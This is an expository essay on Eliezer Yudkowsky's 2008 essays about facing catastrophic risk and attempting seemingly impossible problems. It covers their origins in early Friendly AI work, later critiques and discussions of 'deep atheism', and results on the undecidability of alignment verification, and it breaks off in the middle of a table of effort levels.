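# The rationalist essays on attempting the impossible, and their effect on people working on AI safety

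## The 2008 essays and the problem they were written for

In September and October 2008, Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on artificial intelligence (AI), published a series of essays on the blog Overcoming Bias. They are about how to think and act when a problem looks too hard to solve and failure could mean the end of humanity. Yudkowsky was thinking of the problem of designing an AI more capable than people that would reliably act for their good, which very few people worked on at the time. He asks readers to give up the feeling that things must turn out all right, and then to work harder than they thought they could. The essays became common reading in the community that grew up around his writing, and people disagree about how they affected readers who took them seriously.

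### The writer, the blog and the institute

Yudkowsky grew up in an Orthodox Jewish family and never attended college. In *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins*, an interview for Scientific American's blog network, Horgan calls him "a stubbornly original theorist of intelligence" and says his prose has the arrogance of the self-taught. Overcoming Bias, the blog of the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, was named for cognitive bias, the psychologists' term for systematic mistakes in human thinking. Eleven days after the last of the essays, a reader who blogged as nameandnature (2008) described the purpose of Overcoming Bias as self-help and social change and listed Yudkowsky among its main contributors.

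Yudkowsky posted there daily for two years, and in the preface to the later book edition, *Rationality*, he says that he did a large number of things in those posts completely wrong. In 2009 he founded LessWrong, a forum whose stated aim, quoted in Gasarch's review of one of its printed collections, is to improve its members' "reasoning and decision-making". The readers and writers who gathered around the blog and then the forum became the rationalist community.

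By then Yudkowsky had spent eight years at a small nonprofit, the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). *On Doing the Impossible* (2008) describes how the institute began. In 1998 Yudkowsky had written a long proposal for a "seed AI", a program that would improve its own design. Brian Atkins, who had just sold the company Hypermart, emailed to ask whether a team of reasonable size could build it. Yudkowsky answered that it would take a Manhattan Project and thirty years. A year or two later he heard about open-source software and decided that a small organisation could at least do the groundwork, and in 2000 he founded the institute with Brian and Sabine Atkins.

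According to MIRI (2024), its founders first wanted to reach smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible, which is close to the opposite of its present goal. They assumed that greater intelligence brings greater morality. Yudkowsky also reasoned that about 150,000 people die each day, so if superintelligence would end these deaths, bringing it forward by one hour would save about 6,000 lives. He thought that would be a worthwhile use of a career.

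He also had a more abstract argument, which he criticizes in *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth*. Suppose life has no meaning with probability *p*, in the sense that every outcome has zero utility. The expected value of any action is then *p* × 0 + (1 − *p*) × (its value if life does have meaning). The first term is zero whatever *p* is, so one may act as though life has meaning without knowing what the meaning is. Humans have argued about that for millennia without settling it, but a superintelligence could find out, so he concluded that building one must be the right thing to do.

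The arithmetic of the cancelling step is sound, even if every outcome is worth 100, because adding the same constant to every action doesn't change which one ranks highest. The problem is the step to superintelligence. Yudkowsky had assumed, without noticing, that whatever reasoning would compel any mind to act is also what people mean by "right". Without that assumption, a machine can be arbitrarily intelligent and still not be motivated by what is right.

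### The change of mind

Yudkowsky gave up the plan in 2002. By the previous year he had accepted that an AI's goals might need special care, but he treated this as a precaution and did not slow down. In *My Naturalistic Awakening* he traces the change to a science fiction story he never finished. He had invented a physical effect for it that forced certain outcomes to happen with no mind behind it. Human intelligence and natural selection also steer events towards some outcomes and away from others, and from these three examples he got the general idea of an optimization process, which is anything that squeezes the future into a narrow region of what is possible. Such a process can steer towards any region. When he looked again at his own 1997 design, he concluded that it would have wiped out humanity and converted everything within its reach into generic tools, such as computers with no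 programs to run. *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* describes the practical lesson, which was that he had to stop and admit he was not ready to write code. He had previously built careful arguments for tolerating the risk of a fundamental mistake, and he now saw that however good they were, "Nature was allowed to kill me." Yudkowsky wrote this account from memory six years later, and he concedes that people who were there had already corrected him once and that he is unsure of the order of events. The institute's own history fits the account reasonably well, with a change of direction around 2003.

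### What "Friendly AI" meant

The institute's new subject was Friendly AI, Yudkowsky's early name for an AI more capable than humans that reliably acts for their good, whether or not its manner is pleasant. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) defines Friendliness as the objective the designers are trying to achieve. He warns that even "Artificial Intelligence" is a misleading term, and would have preferred "Really Powerful Optimization Process". The change of vocabulary follows from the change of mind. If a powerful system can pursue any goal, someone has to specify a good one and make sure that the system pursues it. Researchers now call this the alignment problem.

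By 2008 Yudkowsky held two further views that made work on Friendly AI look harder. He wanted the AI to be provably correct, and he did not think anyone could build a powerful system first and make it safe later. In the comments under his essay of 30 September, he wrote that "Do the right thing" is the whole AI, not a module. On this view, Friendly AI research is ordinary research on general intelligence with large parts of the design space ruled out as unstable.

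Some readers found the idea too vague to assess. One complained in the same comments that the blog had run hundreds of posts on Friendly AI without explaining the term, and another wanted a formal definition before taking the warnings seriously. The complaint was partly fair. Yudkowsky had a goal and a list of approaches he thought would fail, and he described himself as having an incomplete map.

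### Why so few people worked on it

Part of the explanation is that AI researchers had promised human-level machines before and failed to deliver them. In *Artificial intelligence as a positive and negative factor in global risk*, a chapter in an Oxford volume on global catastrophes, Yudkowsky (2008) argued that people overestimate how well they understand AI. Yudkowsky also observed that, after those failures, it was daring enough to discuss human-level AI in public, and researchers who went that far were tempted to stop there. Machines far beyond the human level seemed a ridiculous topic, and precautions against them seemed even more ridiculous.

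People who did intend to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system with the broad abilities of a human mind, had other reasons to avoid the problem. Many thought it was impossible, and Yudkowsky admits that he ignored it for years for the same reason. Working on it would not produce a steady supply of publications. He also thought the field's culture punished anyone who wanted to work out the theory first, because lay audiences and fellow researchers wanted to see code, or at least a startup that would write some once it had funding. Developers also feared that if they paused to work on safety, they might lose to rivals who did not.

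Most of this is Yudkowsky's reading of other people's motives, and he grants that such readings are unsafe. The comments on his essay provide a partial check. Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, made the argument about rivals almost exactly as Yudkowsky had described it. Legg thought that solving Friendliness would take longer than building the first powerful AGI, so a group that insisted on solving it first would probably lose the race and be unlikely to affect the future of humanity. He also objected that anyone who studied safety without a concrete design would miss important things. Vladimir Nesov replied that there is no point in arriving sooner unless the plan leads somewhere good.

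Ben Goertzel, also an AGI researcher, disputed the point about culture. He wrote that trying to understand the issues before building anything was already called theoretical AI research, and that a fair share of academics did it. This weakens Yudkowsky's claim that the field had no place for someone who was not ready to write code. It doesn't explain why hardly any of those theorists chose to study safety, and Goertzel himself noted that Yudkowsky's motives differed from the usual ones.

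A few outsiders did take the problem seriously but thought the institute was approaching it the wrong way. Hibbard (2003), in *Critique of the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI*, called it a fundamental error to neglect the political process. According to the guidelines he was criticising, any regulations from Congress would be completely unworkable. The institute has since moved much closer to his position. Duleba (2024), in *MIRI 2024 Communications Strategy*, reports that it now puts policy and communications ahead of technical research and wants the major powers to halt the development of the most advanced AI systems. The 2008 essays, though, addressed individuals and raised the question of what one person or a small group should do about a problem that almost no one else was working on.

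### The order of the essays

Yudkowsky published the seven main essays in nine days. The table also includes two earlier pieces that belong with them. Where an original post does not show the day it was published, the day in the table comes from a later LessWrong series that reposted the essays one at a time, including *Tsuyoku Naritai!* and *My Naturalistic Awakening*.

| Essay | First published | Part of the 2015 book |
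|---|---|---|
| Tsuyoku Naritai! (I Want to Become Stronger) | 27 March 2007 | Challenging the Difficult |
| My Naturalistic Awakening | 25 September 2008 | Yudkowsky's Coming of Age |
| The Magnitude of His Own Folly | 30 September 2008 | Yudkowsky's Coming of Age |
| Trying to Try | 1 October 2008 | Challenging the Difficult |
| Use the Try Harder, Luke | 2 October 2008 | Challenging the Difficult |
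| Beyond the Reach of God | 4 October 2008 | Yudkowsky's Coming of Age |
| On Doing the Impossible | 6 October 2008 | Challenging the Difficult |
| Make an Extraordinary Effort | 7 October 2008 | Challenging the Difficult |
| Shut Up and Do the Impossible! | 8 October 2008 | Challenging the Difficult |

The book is *Rationality: From AI to Zombies*, an ebook of 333 essays chosen from the posts of 2006 to 2009. Its editor, Bensinger, explains in *Beginnings* that "Yudkowsky's Coming of Age" uses Yudkowsky's own intellectual history to illustrate how irrational beliefs develop, while "Challenging the Difficult" asks what it takes to solve a truly hard problem. This division hides how closely the two subjects were interwoven. The book finishes with the danger before it reaches the advice about effort, but the blog mixed them in 2008. "Trying to Try" appeared the day after Yudkowsky's confession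 of folly, and "Beyond the Reach of God", the bleakest essay of the set, appeared two days before "On Doing the Impossible". The demand for effort was his answer to the danger, and is hard to judge fairly without considering that danger.

"Challenging the Difficult" was also longer at first. Bensinger's *Original Sequences* preserves an older index that lists fifteen essays under that title, beginning with one on humility. The book cut the list to eight and moved "Tsuyoku Naritai!" to the front.

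*Tsuyoku Naritai!* is about self-improvement in general and does not mention AI. The title is Japanese for "I want to become stronger", and Yudkowsky's example is a Go player who might say it after losing an important match, or after becoming the best player of all time and still wanting to improve. He contrasts this attitude with a litany that Orthodox Jews recite each year on Yom Kippur, striking the chest at each sin in an alphabetical list. They may not skip sins they avoided that year, and the litany does not end with a promise to do better. Yudkowsky saw the same habit in people who announce with some pride that they are biased and overconfident, and then stop. He wanted them to say what they planned to do about it. The essays of October 2008 treat the resolve to become stronger as the lowest of several grades of effort.

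### The claims and the dispute over their effect

In these essays, Yudkowsky makes three independent claims: that nothing in nature or history protects humanity from the worst outcome, that people should sometimes attempt a problem that looks impossible if enough depends on it, and that someone who sets out only to "try their best" has prepared an excuse for losing. The outlook as a whole, which rejects comforting beliefs and demands extraordinary effort, can be called "heroic epistemology", though the label is not Yudkowsky's own. LessWrong files "The Magnitude of His Own Folly" under a related tag, "Heroic Responsibility". This is the narrower idea that one must ensure a result is achieved and may not blame failure on rules, superiors or other people.

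Opinions differ on how this outlook affected readers. Some people credit the essays with building the dedication that a neglected and unrewarding problem needed. Others think they encouraged grandiosity by inviting readers to see themselves as the few on whom everything depends. Still others think they caused fear, guilt and exhaustion. Signs of all three effects appeared early. Under Yudkowsky's post of 6 October, one reader thanked him and wrote, "you've totally changed my direction". Another, commenting on a later rerun of *Beyond the Reach of God*, admired the essay but thought that its author's stated intention to "fix the universe" sounded completely insane. Yudkowsky expected some readers to be hurt, and he opened that essay by advising people who value their biases for the happiness they bring to consider not reading it, unless they had something to protect.

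## The argument that nothing protects humanity from the worst outcome

Four days after he described his own folly, Yudkowsky published *Beyond the Reach of God*, which explains what he thought had caused it. He had kept assuming, even when things went badly, that everything would be all right in the end, although he had never explicitly believed that humanity was safe. The essay presents a thought experiment he invented to break this habit in himself.

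### A universe with no rule against suffering

The experiment starts with the God that Yudkowsky believed in as a child. This God does not grant every request, such as fetching a lemonade from the refrigerator, just as good parents don't do everything their children ask. But a good parent would not let a toddler walk in front of a car, and in the same way there must be some level of horror at which God steps in. Believers can argue about where the threshold lies, but Yudkowsky thinks anyone who says God never steps in, however bad things get, is protecting the belief from evidence against it. His example of something past the threshold is the complete destruction of a mind.

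Now suppose that someone tries to escape God's reach by building a universe inside a computer. Yudkowsky's example is the Game of Life, which the mathematician John Conway devised. Nobody plays it in the usual sense. It is an endless grid of square cells, each alive or dead and each touching eight others, and all the cells change together, step by step, according to fixed rules:

- A cell with exactly three living neighbours is alive at the next step, whatever it was before.
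- A cell with exactly two living neighbours stays as it is.
- Every other cell is dead at the next step.

Take a row of three living cells. The middle cell has two living neighbours and survives, while the cells at the ends have one each and die. The empty cells directly above and below the middle one have three living neighbours, so they come alive, and the row turns into a column. One step later it is a row again. (Yudkowsky's own short version of the rules leaves out the births, without which no pattern could grow, but his argument doesn't depend on this.)

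Mathematicians have proved that the Game of Life is Turing-complete, so with the right starting pattern it can carry out any computation an ordinary computer can. If a mind is a kind of computation, a large enough grid could contain people. Several commenters objected that many theists and some philosophers reject this premise. Yudkowsky was mainly writing for readers who accept it.

In Yudkowsky's thought experiment, if somebody ran a grid simulation in which people were tortured for no reason, God would change the computer's transistors, so every universe that anyone actually builds is fair. Yudkowsky therefore asks what would follow mathematically from a given starting pattern and set of rules. God can stop the computer, but He can't change the answer, any more than He can make seven an even number.

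In that purely mathematical world, each state follows only from the one before it. People fall ill because viruses happened to evolve, and they learn no lesson from it. The equivalent of Genghis Khan can murder a million people and live more happily than most. Even if his victims are innocent and pray, they "will be saved only if the right cells happen to be 0 or 1". Yudkowsky then suggests that this world resembles ours.

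In the last step, he puts the two universes side by side and leaves readers to recognise their own, without proving which it is. Anyone who already thinks that physical law governs everything should accept the conclusion at once, because the known laws contain no term for how much people suffer. A theist has no such reason to accept it, and one commenter complained that the essay's argument was the old argument from evil, which believers answer by pointing to human free will. Another replied that the essay's message was to act as though God won't save you, which is different from claiming that there is no God.

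A commenter raised a more technical objection, quoting the computer scientist John McCarthy. In the 1950s, McCarthy had hoped that the smallest possible universal computer would reveal something about the nature of computation. It didn't, because simpler machines needed more elaborate ways of encoding information. A person in the Game of Life would likewise need an enormous and intricate starting pattern, and perhaps no such pattern can produce a tyrant who feels no gloom about his crimes. The commenter did not find this plausible, but thought the game's three rules could not settle it. The best reply in the thread was that any such constraint would be a fact about people and societies, not about the basic laws of the universe. That makes it something to look for in history, and the example of Stalin, who died in office at 74, is not encouraging.

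### Atheists who still think some things are not allowed

Yudkowsky also aimed the experiment at the many atheists who read Overcoming Bias. He thought many people had given up God but kept the feeling that certain outcomes are "not allowed". They had moved their trust to democracy, technology, or positive-sum games (dealings that leave everyone better off). They accept that what they trust will sometimes fail in small ways, but they don't think it can lead to anything truly terrible. They may feel sure that modern liberal democracies will never legalise torture, or that no single invention could do more harm than all earlier technology has done good. Yudkowsky had once felt that human extinction was not allowed.

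He responds by asking what prevents it. Readers, he says, should be able to picture at least one universe with consistent physical laws in which the dreadful thing happens. If they can't, they "aren't yet ready to argue probabilities".

Yudkowsky's claim that the clever arguments for safety all come from this deeper belief is weaker. It is a guess about other people's motives, and someone can have good reasons for confidence. A person might expect democracies to avoid certain disasters because voters can remove a bad government and courts can overrule it. One can study how often these mechanisms have worked and when they fail. Yudkowsky's question helps separate people who can name a mechanism from people who only have a feeling, but it doesn't measure how strong that mechanism is.

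### The Second World War as a test case

Yudkowsky's historical example is Adolf Hitler, who would never have existed if his parents had made love an hour earlier, because a different sperm would have fertilised the egg. Yudkowsky called it unreasonable to believe that someone else would then have taken Hitler's place and that the war would have happened much as it did. People conclude this because it seems out of proportion for millions of lives to depend on such a small change. From what he had read, Yudkowsky thought Hitler's personality drove events, often against the advice of his generals, and he had heard of no empirical reason to doubt this.

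A commenter on Overcoming Bias argued that Europe was so ready for war that something else would have started it without Hitler. As evidence, the commenter cited the economist John Maynard Keynes, who warned in 1919 that the Treaty of Versailles was preparing another war, when he had almost certainly never heard of Hitler. Yudkowsky's reply in the thread was milder than his essay. He claimed that without Hitler the century would have gone "substantially differently" and that the war "might not have happened".

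Historians mostly support the milder claim. Kershaw, in *The Challenge of Confronting Hitler's Moral Stain on Europe*, writes that it would be absurd either to reduce the war and the Holocaust to one man's actions or to deny that Hitler was central to them. Möller, quoted in The Counterfactual History Review's *A Questionable Counterfactual* (2014), thinks that without Hitler the war would have differed in its radicalism and timing. Luck also played a part in Hitler's rise. A review in The New York Review of Books describes his meeting with the former chancellor Papen on 4 January 1933, which ended his political isolation, as a pure stroke of luck. But he also needed the right conditions. Hans Frank, a Nazi jurist quoted in The Counterfactual History Review's *More History Without Hitler* (2014), reflected while awaiting execution at Nuremberg that Hitler had been possible in Germany "only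 at that very moment".

The likelihood of another great European war after 1919 is a separate question from whether the Second World War and the Holocaust depended on Hitler. Keynes's warning addresses the first question and shows that Yudkowsky was wrong to say there was no empirical reason for doubt. The historians are much closer to Yudkowsky on the second. Nobody can rerun the century to check, and Cass R. Sunstein's review of *Altered Pasts* reports that many historians regard counterfactual history as a parlour game. The review also describes hindsight bias, the tendency to judge that whatever happened was bound to happen. That bias is a reason to be suspicious when the war looks inevitable.

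The example also fits the essay less well than it seems. If Versailles had made mass slaughter almost certain whoever led Germany, that would not have made the people of 1919 any safer. Someone who thinks the war was inevitable may want large events to have large causes, but they are not assuming that horrors are forbidden. The commenter who raised Keynes still accepted Yudkowsky's general thesis, and suggested Napoleon as a better example of how much can depend on one person.

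### From possible to probable

One reader of Overcoming Bias, whom Yudkowsky addressed as Robin, agreed that very bad things can happen for little reason. But he wrote that people would still want "positive arguments" before assigning large probabilities to the scenarios Yudkowsky wanted them to worry about. Yudkowsky answered "fair enough" and added that no amount of argument will convince someone who is certain that everything will be all right.

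Both of them were right, and Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on evidence, shows why. Let *C* be a catastrophe and *E* some new evidence about it. Then:

P(*C* | *E*) = P(*E* | *C*) × P(*C*) / P(*E*)

Someone who thinks that *C* is not allowed has in effect set P(*C*) to zero. The right-hand side is then zero whatever the evidence, so this person can never learn that the danger is real. The thought experiment is a good argument against assigning zero, but it doesn't help in choosing another probability, which could be one in a billion or one in two.

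People can't even decide which catastrophe to worry about from possibility alone. Philosophers make a similar point against Pascal's wager, the argument that one should believe in God because the possible reward is infinite. There are many possible gods, some of whom might punish the belief, and the wager gives no reason to choose one over another. Someone who accepts that anything can happen still needs specific evidence about AI, pandemics, or nuclear war.

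This distinction is easy to lose in practice. Some rationalists hold a winter gathering called Secular Solstice, and *Beyond the Reach of God* is a common reading at its darkest point. A Christian who works at an AI safety office attended the one in Berkeley and objected, in *General Thoughts on Secular Solstice*, that the speakers had promoted concern about AI by treating it as common knowledge, without arguing for it. In the comments, a regular organiser defended the reading and summarised its message as "Humanity does not have plot armor", meaning the luck that keeps the hero of a story alive. That summary is fair, but people who hear the reading alongside talks about AI can easily go home with a high estimate of the danger, though nobody has argued for that estimate.

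Some commenters argued that if there is any fixed chance of destruction in each period, it must happen eventually. This is true. With a constant 1% risk per century, humanity has about a 37% chance of lasting 100 centuries and less than a one in 20,000 chance of lasting 1,000. Others pointed out that the risk could fall. If it started at 1% and halved every century, the chance of surviving forever would be about 98%. Yudkowsky hoped for something like this. He thought people couldn't change physics but might be able to "build some guardrails" in the part of the universe they can affect.

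Even if disaster is very likely, a particular reader is obliged to act only if their effort would reduce the danger enough to be worthwhile. For many people in 2008, it was hard to see how it could. When a commenter asked what ordinary readers should do besides give money, Yudkowsky replied that working out how to use volunteers was extraordinarily difficult.

### Whether a good record is evidence

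Humanity has survived everything so far, and on many measures life has improved enormously. People who feel safe often cite this record, and it is evidence about the future as long as the causes behind it continue. Yudkowsky is too quick to treat their trust as a leftover from religion.

But survival is weaker evidence than it looks. Suppose civilisations like ours had a 50% chance of destroying themselves each century. Only about one in a thousand would last ten centuries, yet all the survivors would look back on a perfect record. The physicist Michael Nielsen describes this selection effect in a footnote to *Notes on deep atheism* (2025), where he notes that people can wonder whether the universe is friendly only if it is friendly enough to contain them. The effect matters less for smaller disasters, because wars and plagues that kill a tenth of the population leave plenty of witnesses.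 A decline in those would therefore be better evidence than survival is.

A new technology can also remove the causes that kept people safe. In an earlier essay, *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*, Nielsen (2024) agrees with the mathematician John von Neumann that humanity has handled the problems created by science surprisingly well. But he worries about what he calls recipes for ruin, which are simple, cheap instructions that would let an individual or a small group do catastrophic damage. None is known today. He doesn't find this very reassuring, because the atomic bomb would also have seemed absurd before people understood the physics. The bomb brings together two inert pieces of material, each small enough for one person to carry. Admiral William Leahy, who had taught physics and chemistry, said as "an expert in explosives" that it would never go off, but his long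 experience was all with chemical explosives.

Nielsen thinks that recipes for ruin will probably be discovered one day and that superintelligent AI would speed up their discovery. He admits that he gives no detailed argument for this and that sceptics may reasonably ask for one. When Leo Szilard and Albert Einstein warned President Roosevelt about nuclear weapons, they told him which materials would split and why. Nielsen adds that such detail is harder to give for a superintelligence, since people can't describe a plan that only a more capable mind would find. The difficulty is real, but it isn't evidence that such a plan exists. So the good record deserves some weight, and how much depends on how closely the new danger resembles the old ones.

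### Deep atheism and the fear of AI

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2024), in *Deep atheism and AI risk*, gave the outlook behind Yudkowsky's essay its best-known name, "deep atheism". He defines shallow atheism as the belief that there is no all-powerful, all-knowing and perfectly good God. Deep atheists share this belief and also mistrust intelligence and nature as a whole. They look everywhere for the misplaced trust they see in religious believers, including in attitudes to parents, teachers, science and the rationalist community itself.

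Carlsmith separates several ideas that Yudkowsky tends to combine. One is the rule that people should try to see the world as it is, and may not dismiss a hypothesis because it would be too horrible. Carlsmith accepts this rule. The other ideas are claims about how far particular things deserve trust, and these need evidence. A perfectly rational person could in principle investigate, find that their parents are sane and their civilisation competent, and relax. Carlsmith also cites Kaj Sotala's point that vigilance uses resources, so the mere possibility of danger does not justify it. Someone who checks everything their doctor says, for example, needs a reason to think they will do better than the doctor.

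Deep atheism also affects what to expect before looking at the evidence. If a good God made the world, then whatever exists is probably good in some way, even if nobody can see how. Without God, that reason to expect goodness is gone. Carlsmith compares this situation to shaking a box of sand. If "good" means a sandcastle, the sand will almost certainly not land that way, and Yudkowsky's idea of a good future is at least as specific as a sandcastle. But the result depends on one's ethics, since most arrangements of sand are fine if "good" only means an absence of suffering.

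The fear of AI comes from applying the same reasoning to minds. When Yudkowsky gave up his first plan, he had concluded that intelligence does not supply an agent's basic goals. Evolution gave humans goals that include love and friendship. An AI gets its goals in some other way, and if they come out wrong, greater intelligence will only make it better at pursuing them. Carlsmith points out that few philosophers who believe in objective moral truths rely on the idea that any sufficiently intelligent mind would discover and obey them. Most allow that an AI might know what is good and not care, in which case moral truths would not protect humanity.

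Critics' best reply to the comparison with sand draws on Carlsmith's point that expectations formed before looking at the evidence can quickly become irrelevant. Most arrangements of atoms are not cars, but it takes very little evidence to establish that there is a car in the driveway. An AI's goals are not random either, because they come from a training process that people design. Evidence about that process, reassuring or not, should count for more than a general expectation about minds.

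### Other ways to see an indifferent universe

Nielsen shares much of this picture but describes himself as an "optimistic cosmist". In *Notes on deep atheism* he agrees that the laws of physics do not obviously favor people, but he is surprised by how much safety people have built anyway. Small physical systems such as human beings can understand and improve their surroundings, though it is easy to imagine a universe in which no creature could understand or control anything. Arrangements like immune systems and courts of law protect whole populations. Several billion people will live past 70 and have enough to eat for most of their lives.

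A deep atheist can accept all of this. Yudkowsky also hoped that people could make their part of the universe fairer, and safe places are possible but not guaranteed to last. Nielsen himself takes seriously Nick Bostrom's Vulnerable World Hypothesis, roughly the idea that most civilisations will eventually discover a technology that destroys them. If that is true, the same features of the universe that let people build safe places also let them destroy everything, and he says that the prospect of superintelligence is testing his optimism. Still, his essay corrects the impression that an indifferent universe must be hostile. People have built protections that work, and any estimate of the danger should include them.

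Carlsmith ended his series with a different kind of reply. He remains sympathetic to the view that neither nature nor intelligence can be "counted on to end up good", but he thinks this doesn't determine a person's attitude to the world. Parents love a five-year-old without trusting the child with the family finances. Someone can look at a dark universe with horror, like the writer H. P. Lovecraft, or with wonder, like the astronomer Carl Sagan, and Carlsmith prefers Sagan's attitude. His reply answers people who think the argument leads to despair, but it doesn't make the catastrophe less likely, and he doesn't suggest that it does.

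A reviewer who reread Carlsmith's essay for LessWrong two years later doubted that anyone could settle whether deep atheism is correct. In the reviewer's view, people's values and deepest expectations about reality are too complicated to write out as explicit reasoning, so a skilled writer can argue persuasively for either side without addressing the real basis of the belief. The reviewer was firmer about whether people should adopt deep atheism, and did not expect good consequences if ordinary people tried to commit themselves to it. Nielsen is also cautious about whether it is correct. He thinks that words like "friendly" and "hostile" would need a great deal of work before the question could be a scientific one.

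The doubt is reasonable for the outlook as a whole, but less so for its parts. Logic is enough to show that a catastrophe can happen in a lawful universe. Whether constant vigilance is worthwhile depends on the person and the danger. People can investigate whether more capable AI systems have better goals. Someone can therefore accept Yudkowsky's basic point but reject the general distrust that often comes with it.

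### Who the essay was for

Near the end of the essay, Yudkowsky returned to his opening warning. Readers who put happiness first, he wrote, could think about how unprotected they are just long enough to wear a seatbelt, give some money to an organisation working on existential risk, and sign up for cryonics, which means freezing a body after death in the hope that future medicine can revive it. He thought only people who planned to confront a deadly problem directly had to face the thought in full.

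Yudkowsky also warned readers that facing the danger might not help them. A twelfth-century peasant could do nothing to avoid annihilation, even with a perfect understanding of the situation. Yudkowsky thought that readers who assumed a rationalist must be able to find a way out by fully understanding the danger were again assuming that something would protect them, in this case rationality.

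## The argument for attempting problems that seem impossible

Two days after *Beyond the Reach of God*, Yudkowsky published *On Doing the Impossible*, the first of three essays on consecutive days about what someone should do when they can see no way to prevent a danger. He thought that people dismiss problems as impossible long before they know enough to judge, and that a person should sometimes take on one that seems impossible if enough depends on it.

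### Two meanings of "impossible"

According to Yudkowsky, people use "impossible" in two ways. Sometimes they mean there is a mathematical proof, which holds as long as its axioms do. Much more often they mean "I can't see any way to do that", and he realised he had only ever used the word in this looser sense.

In the looser sense, people call a problem impossible when they can't think of a way to solve it, and they treat this as a fact about the problem. After a year or two of study, they might understand the subject well enough to see how to approach it, if they have the ability and avoid dead ends. But few people spend that long on something they believe is impossible, so most never gain the understanding that would correct their first impression. Yudkowsky calls this a vicious cycle.

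Yudkowsky's evidence is mostly his own career. He long ignored Friendly AI because he thought it was impossible, then came to see it as merely extremely difficult. As he learned more, individual problems frightened him less, but his workload grew because he kept moving problems from the "impossible" list to the list of things he had to do. He doubts that he could have faced the whole list at the start.

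This history supports the argument less than it seems to. Yudkowsky also recalls that open-source software made his first AI project seem slightly less impossible, and he now calls that strategy "entirely wrong". A problem can start to look easier because someone understands it better or because they have made a plausible mistake, and they may not be able to tell which.

Some evidence also comes from workshops run by a LessWrong writer who posts as Raemon, in which participants try to solve physics puzzles from first principles. In *What are the skills for communicating "impossible problems can be defeated"*, Raemon describes participants who work for an hour, get the wrong answer and insist that the task was impossible without more knowledge of physics. They put a lot of effort into repeating this and almost none into working out how they could have solved the puzzle, although clever people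 with no physics training often solve these puzzles in a few hours. A critic in the same thread objected that "impossible" is the wrong word, and that people choose it because it sounds more impressive than "very hard". Raemon replied that the two words prompt different habits of thought, so people need practice with the feeling of impossibility itself. The workshops show the vicious cycle on a small scale, but they reveal little about problems that nobody has solved, because the puzzles have known answers and were chosen partly because beginners can find them.

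### What a proof rules out

Part of the alignment problem is strictly impossible. *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo et al., 2024) shows that no general procedure can decide whether an arbitrary AI model meets a given standard of alignment. The proof uses Rice's theorem, which applies to almost any question about what a program does rather than how its code is written.

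To prove the theorem, suppose a perfect safety checker existed. For any harmless program, we could write a second program that runs the first one and then does something unsafe. The second program is unsafe only if the first one eventually finishes, so the checker could determine whether any given program finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can do this for every program, so a perfect checker can't exist.

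Melo and colleagues also offer a way around the obstacle. Designers can build an AI from a finite set of operations that they have already proved to be aligned, so that the guarantee comes with the design. Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, is more pessimistic. He accepts that someone might verify one fixed system at one moment, but he proves that no algorithm can tell, for every system that rewrites itself, whether it will still be safe after its next change. He concludes that only systems whose behaviour has stopped evolving, which he does not count as general, can have a lasting certificate.

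That conclusion depends largely on the definition of "general". The theorem might not apply to a system that made only the changes it could prove safe, and Gumbau Mezquita treats such restrictions as a sacrifice of generality, speed or exactness. Both papers rule out a universal test for safety, but neither proves that a safe AI cannot exist. Yudkowsky wanted to write one particular program together with its proof.

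One of Yudkowsky's rules for problems that seem impossible, in *Shut Up and Do the Impossible!*, is that someone who can state exactly why a thing is impossible is often close to a solution. The theorems that rule out a single checker for all programs are a good example, because they show which demand designers have to give up. Databases spread over many computers are a similar case. Remmelt (2023), in *The Control Problem*, lists them among problems that proved unsolvable, since no such database can always be consistent, always be available and also survive a broken network. Engineers build useful databases anyway by choosing which of these properties to weaken.

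Raemon has tried to turn the rule into an exercise in *What are your impossible problems?* (2025). People list precisely what makes a goal impossible, hoping that some items will turn out to be merely very hard. One commenter estimated that goals they had shied away from turned out to be truly impossible about half the time. This estimate relies on one person's memory and covers only things they already wanted to do. Still, if the true figure is anywhere near half, it is worth spending an afternoon on the list.

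### Confusing problems and well-understood ones

Yudkowsky thinks the better seemingly impossible problems to practise on are those that confuse people, such as how to explain consciousness, because nobody knows how much work will remain when the confusion clears. He considers building a star or a perpetual motion machine a bad problem to practise on. Physicists know roughly how a star burns, so they also know that it would be hard to build one, and they understand gears well enough to prove that no arrangement of them will run forever.

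Suppose, using invented numbers, that someone initially gives a problem a 50% chance of being solvable. If they know the field well, they might have a 90% chance of seeing a route to a solution if one exists, so when they see none, their estimate should fall to about 9%. In a field that confuses them, they might have only a 5% chance of seeing the route, so their estimate should fall only to about 49%. A first impression of impossibility is therefore strong evidence in a familiar field but almost no evidence in a confusing one. Confusion is still not a reason for optimism, because the estimate doesn't rise in either case.

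The example of perpetual motion also works against Yudkowsky. Remmelt quotes Leonardo da Vinci mocking people in 1494 for seeking such a machine, more than three centuries before physicists established the conservation of energy. The problem was confusing throughout that time, and an inventor following Yudkowsky's advice could have thought it an excellent one to attempt. People can usually tell which confusing problems were hopeless only after they understand them. Studying perpetual motion was still useful, because people eventually learned why the machines can't work, but an inventor who spent a career trying to build one would have wasted it.

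Yudkowsky takes some of his case from the mathematician Richard Hamming, who used to ask other scientists what the important problems in their fields were and why they weren't working on them. But in *You and Your Research*, Hamming (1986) called a problem important only if someone had "a reasonable attack" on it, a condition Yudkowsky leaves out. Time travel, teleportation and antigravity did not qualify, and nobody at Bell Labs worked on them while Hamming was there, although success would have guaranteed a Nobel Prize. In his experience, great scientists keep 10 to 20 important problems in mind and drop everything else when a new idea bears on one of them. He also set aside Friday afternoons, about a tenth of his working time, to think about the larger questions.

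Hamming's method takes little effort and is probably the better advice for most research, but it suits problems that can wait. Yudkowsky thought AI safety couldn't wait, because other people would build powerful systems whether or not anyone had found a way to make them safe. That urgency is a good reason to look for a way to attack the problem instead of waiting for one to turn up, but it doesn't make the problem easier to solve.

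### Four levels of effort

The last two essays arrange effort in four levels. Each level is supposed to supply something that the one before it lacks.

| Level | What it asks for | Why it may not be enough |
|---|---|---|
| Tsuyoku naritai | Steady improvement on past failures | Improvement can be too slow, and sometimes there is only one attempt |
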